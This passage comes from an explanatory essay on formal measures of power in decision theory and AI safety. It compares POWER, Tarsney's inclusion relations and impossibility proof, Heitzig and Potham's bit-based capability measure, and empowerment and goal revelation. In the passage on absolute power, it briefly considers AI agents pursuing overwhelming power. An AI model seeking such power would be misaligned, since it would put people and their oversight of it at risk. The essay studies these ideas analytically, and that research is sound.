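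| Relation | What A's set must contain | Random agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | B's lotteries and at least one more | More likely A |
| Interiority | B's lotteries, strictly inside | A with probability 1 |
| Relabelled inclusion | A relabelled copy of B's lotteries and at least one more | A at least as likely as B |
| Relabelled interiority | A relabelled copy of B's lotteries, strictly inside | More likely A |

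The third row is weaker than one might expect. In Tarsney's counterexample, given here with colours for the outcomes, B offers one lottery and A offers two:

| Lottery | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's only lottery | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| A's first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| A's second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping red and blue turns B's lottery into A's first lottery, so A has more power under the relabelled relation. But A's second lottery doesn't change any agent's choice between A and B, because an agent that prefers red to blue still chooses B, and one that prefers blue would have chosen A without it.

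The second lottery does raise the average optimal reward, because it benefits agents that prefer blue. With uniform IID rewards, the average is about 0.53 at A and 0.50 at B. Tarsney's test, like optimality probability, doesn't measure the size of that benefit.

### Pairs that stay unranked

Tarsney proves that no relation could both fill all the gaps in the ranking and predict the choices of random agents in general. His proof compares the power to avoid one outcome with the power to promote one.

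Suppose a family will get one of four houses. One housing office lets them rule out a house, then picks from the other three with equal odds. A second office lets them name a favourite, which they get with probability 1/2, and they get each of the others with probability 1/6. A family that would be happy with any house but one does better at the first office, where they are certain to get a house they like, than at the second, where their chance is 5/6. A family that wants only one house does better at the second office, where their chance is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Neither office's rules favour a particular house, so treating the houses alike cannot settle which office gives more power.

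The two offices can be compared by their averages for any given D, but the result depends on D. Suppose each house is independently worth 1 with a probability of 90%, and 0 otherwise. The first office then averages 0.98 and the second 0.93. If the probability is 10%, the first averages 0.13 and the second 0.18. With uniform rewards, both average 0.60.

Tarsney considers one complete measure, which takes the highest probability with which the agent can end up in each set of outcomes and averages it over all the sets. This is average optimal value with a particular D, in which each goal gives a reward of 1 to the outcomes in one set and 0 to the rest, and all the goals count equally. His proof rules out this measure, and POWER under any other fixed D, as a general predictor.

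He concludes that a definition of power based only on first principles must either leave some pairs unranked or fail to predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. The idea that power is useful for most goals may therefore be of little help in predicting how real agents will behave.

Absolute power is the main exception. An agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty can choose any possible lottery, so no goal gives it a reason to prefer another position. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, so Tarsney expects his results to be more informative about AI agents with a good chance of overwhelming power than about agents with many rivals. For agents with many rivals, seeking power is risky and often means giving up other things, such as a quiet life.

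Someone can have absolute power in this sense without anyone else losing out. In another of his examples, each of several friends ordering a pizza together has absolute power over it, because the others would accept any toppings they suggested.

Leaving some pairs of states unranked seems less serious in a definition of power than in a forecast of behaviour. The order of an unranked pair depends on what the agent might want, and a user of POWER should know about that dependence anyway. But inclusion leaves eight of the ten pairs in the five-state world unranked, so it works better as a check on POWER than as a replacement.

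### Counting goals in bits

Heitzig and Potham need a number, because they want AI systems to protect and increase people's power without having to guess what those people want. They combine a person's capabilities C₁, C₂ and so on, each the discounted probability of attaining one goal, as follows:

power in bits = log₂(C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + …)

The exponent ζ is greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from seven axioms, four of which lead to a sum:

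- The names of the goals don't matter.
- Power rises continuously with each capability.
- If a goal has the same capability in two positions, that shared value doesn't affect which position ranks higher.
- Adding a goal that the person cannot attain changes nothing.

Any measure that meets these conditions applies the same function to each capability, mapping 0 to 0, and ranks positions by the sum of the results. An equally weighted average meets the first three conditions but not the last.

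The fifth axiom is a preference for reliability. If a person has a 50% chance at each of two goals, making one certain and the other impossible counts as a gain in power, although the average stays the same. Their earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, compares a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses, which together offer four outcomes that the person can each reach with a 50% chance. At ζ = 2, the choice between certain outcomes gives 1 bit of power and the choice between coin tosses gives 0. The authors want this preference because it gives an AI system a reason to reduce uncertainty for people.

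The sixth axiom requires the order of positions to stay the same when a delay shrinks every capability by the same factor. Together with the other axioms, it implies that the function is a constant times C^ζ, with ζ above 1.

The last axiom requires power to add up across unrelated choices. A person who can have any of four lunches has 2 bits, and one who can see any of eight films has 3. Someone with both choices can attain any of 4 × 8 = 32 combinations, which is 5 bits. Only a logarithm turns this multiplication into addition. The logarithm sets the unit but never changes which of two positions has more power, and the earlier paper calls this part of the formula somewhat arbitrary.

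The following table applies the formula to several positions with the same eight goals, ignoring delay. Only one goal can come true.

| Position | Average capability | Bits at ζ = 1 | Bits at ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can attain any of the eight for certain | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Can attain either of two for certain, never the other six | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Has a 25% chance of whichever goal they pursue | 0.25 | 1 | −1 |
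| Gets the same goal whatever they do | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| Gets one of the eight at random whatever they do | 0.125 | 0 | −3 |

The second and third positions have the same average, but at ζ = 2 the sum is 1² + 1² = 2 for the second and 8 × 0.25² = 0.5 for the third. Their powers are therefore 1 bit and −1 bit.

Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2 partly because it puts the first and last rows at equal distances from zero, at 3 and −3 bits. The person decides everything in the first row, and chance decides everything in the last.

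The third and fourth rows are harder to accept. Someone who can double the chance of any goal they choose, from 12.5% to 25%, has real influence over what happens, yet scores a full bit lower than someone who has no influence because they get the same result whatever they do. At ζ = 2, the first person would need a chance of more than 35% at every goal to overtake the second. As part of a definition of power, the reliability axiom can give certainty more weight than choice, though it seems sensible when an AI system is deciding how to help people.

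The 2026 version has no negative scores because it requires every state to satisfy at least one possible goal. The person then always has at least one goal already met, with a capability of 1, so power cannot fall below 0. The odd ranking remains. If each position in the table also has one separate goal already met, the person with a 25% chance has 0.58 bits of power, and the person with the fixed result has 1 bit.

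### Longer lists and larger menus

Suppose a person can reach only two of eight goals, both with certainty. Adding a ninth goal that they can't reach lowers the average from 0.25 to 0.22 but leaves their power at 1 bit. Like the average, POWER can fall when a goal is added. If the new goal takes a tenth of the weight in D, and a state offers no reward for it, that state's POWER falls by a tenth.

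Adding a goal that is equally out of reach from two positions doesn't change their order, whether the measure is an average or a count. The choice matters when comparing scores based on different lists of goals. For example, the invention of a private spacecraft would lower the average capability of everyone who can't afford one, even though they would have lost nothing. A count seems better than an average for such comparisons.

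Power measured by attainable goals depends on how the goals are described. Describing one of the two certain goals as two separate goals, both certain, raises the person's power from 1 bit to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and raises the average to 0.33. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that scores can be distorted when some goals come in more variations than others. They suggest deriving the goals from the model, most simply by making every state a goal.

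In the five-state world, with γ at 0.9 and ζ at 2, this definition gives the dead end 0 bits and both the fork and the shuttle 0.86. Adding the lamp with two settings gives the dead end 0.86 bits too, so the result still depends on how the states are chosen, even though the definition no longer requires a choice of goals.

They also mention replacing the plain sum with an average weighted by beliefs about a person's goals, which would bring back something like D. If those weights must sum to 1, an unattainable goal lowers the score again.

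The exponent also matters when people make mistakes. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person, who chooses better options more often but not always, wants one particular item on a menu. With β = 2, the chance of picking it is 88% when the menu has two items, 60% when it has six and 13% when it has fifty.

| Items on the menu | Bits at ζ = 1 | Bits at ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 1.84 | 1.09 |
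| 50 | 2.71 | −0.22 |

When ζ = 1, a longer menu always gives more power, no matter how often the person picks the wrong item. For larger exponents, Heitzig and Potham calculate that the best menu has about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) items, which is roughly six here. An assistant using their measure would therefore avoid overwhelming people with choices. Their preference for reliability seems more persuasive in this case, since few people would feel powerful if they usually picked the wrong item.

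### Goal revelation and empowerment

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, allow ζ to equal 1 as well. With a fixed list of N goals, their equations then give

power in bits = log₂ N + log₂(average capability)

At ζ = 1, the logarithmic measure ranks states in the same order as the plain average of capabilities. N is the same for every state, so a state with a higher average also has more bits.

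That average can still differ from POWER, because a capability counts reaching a state but not staying there. When each goal is to reach a single terminal state, and an optimal agent has not yet reached any of these states, each capability is γ times the agent's POWER for that goal. The two measures then rank the agent's possible positions in the same order.

The paper's main subject is the link with empowerment, a measure that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Empowerment is the most information that an agent's actions could carry into its future, and its definition doesn't involve goals. If each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can produce.

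Turner and colleagues argue that empowerment misjudges some states. The usual version looks only at where the agent is after a chosen number of steps. In one of their examples, the result depends on whether that number is odd or even, so it never settles as the number grows. They also object that the two towns with cafés and hotels both have an empowerment of 1 bit, although the second offers more freedom. In each town, a traveller can be in either of two hotels after two steps. The criticism is fair, but it applies to the version that looks only at the endpoint. As Turner and colleagues acknowledge, one could count whole paths instead. The first town then has two paths, or 1 bit, and the second has four, or 2 bits.

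Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a version based on whole paths and connect it with power through a quantity they call goal revelation. This is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. If eight goals are equally likely and each leads to its own result, the result identifies the goal, and revelation is 3 bits. If the same thing happens whatever the person wants, revelation is 0. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that

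a minimum set by power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information carried by the person's actual actions ≤ empowerment

The minimum comes from imagining an observer who guesses that the person wanted whatever they got. If people usually attain their goals, the guess is usually right, so the result must carry information about the goal. For two goals, each attained 90% of the time, the minimum is 0.53 bits. The next inequality holds because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions. The last one holds because empowerment is the maximum over every possible way of acting, including the person's own. The minimum also requires that the goals are equally likely, that none is met at the start, and that no two can both be satisfied.

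None of these inequalities holds in reverse. In one of the paper's examples, a robot assistant can connect a person's controls either to seven switches or to the doors of four rooms, for three steps. With the switches, the person has eight choices at each step, including doing nothing, so there are 8³ = 512 possible paths and empowerment is 9 bits. With the doors, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or stay out, so there are 13 possible paths and empowerment is about 3.7 bits. If the person's only goals are to be in one of the rooms, they are certain to be able to achieve any of them with the doors but can achieve none with the switches. An assistant that maximized empowerment would still connect the switches.

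Goal revelation has a different weakness, because it can stay high even when users don't get what they want. Suppose one button brings tea and another coffee, each with 90% reliability, and then someone swaps the wires without telling the user. An observer who knows about the swap can still work out which drink the user wanted, so revelation stays at 0.9 bits. But a user who keeps pressing the same buttons never gets the right drink, so their capability for both goals is 0.

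Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states. In every state the agent chose once from eight actions, which led to one of five outcomes, and every outcome was a possible goal. Rankings by empowerment and by the minimum based on power had an average Kendall correlation of 0.58, where 1 means identical order. Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state in 58% of the environments, and goal revelation and the minimum did so in 42%. The absence of useless switches and swapped wires made agreement more likely in these environments.
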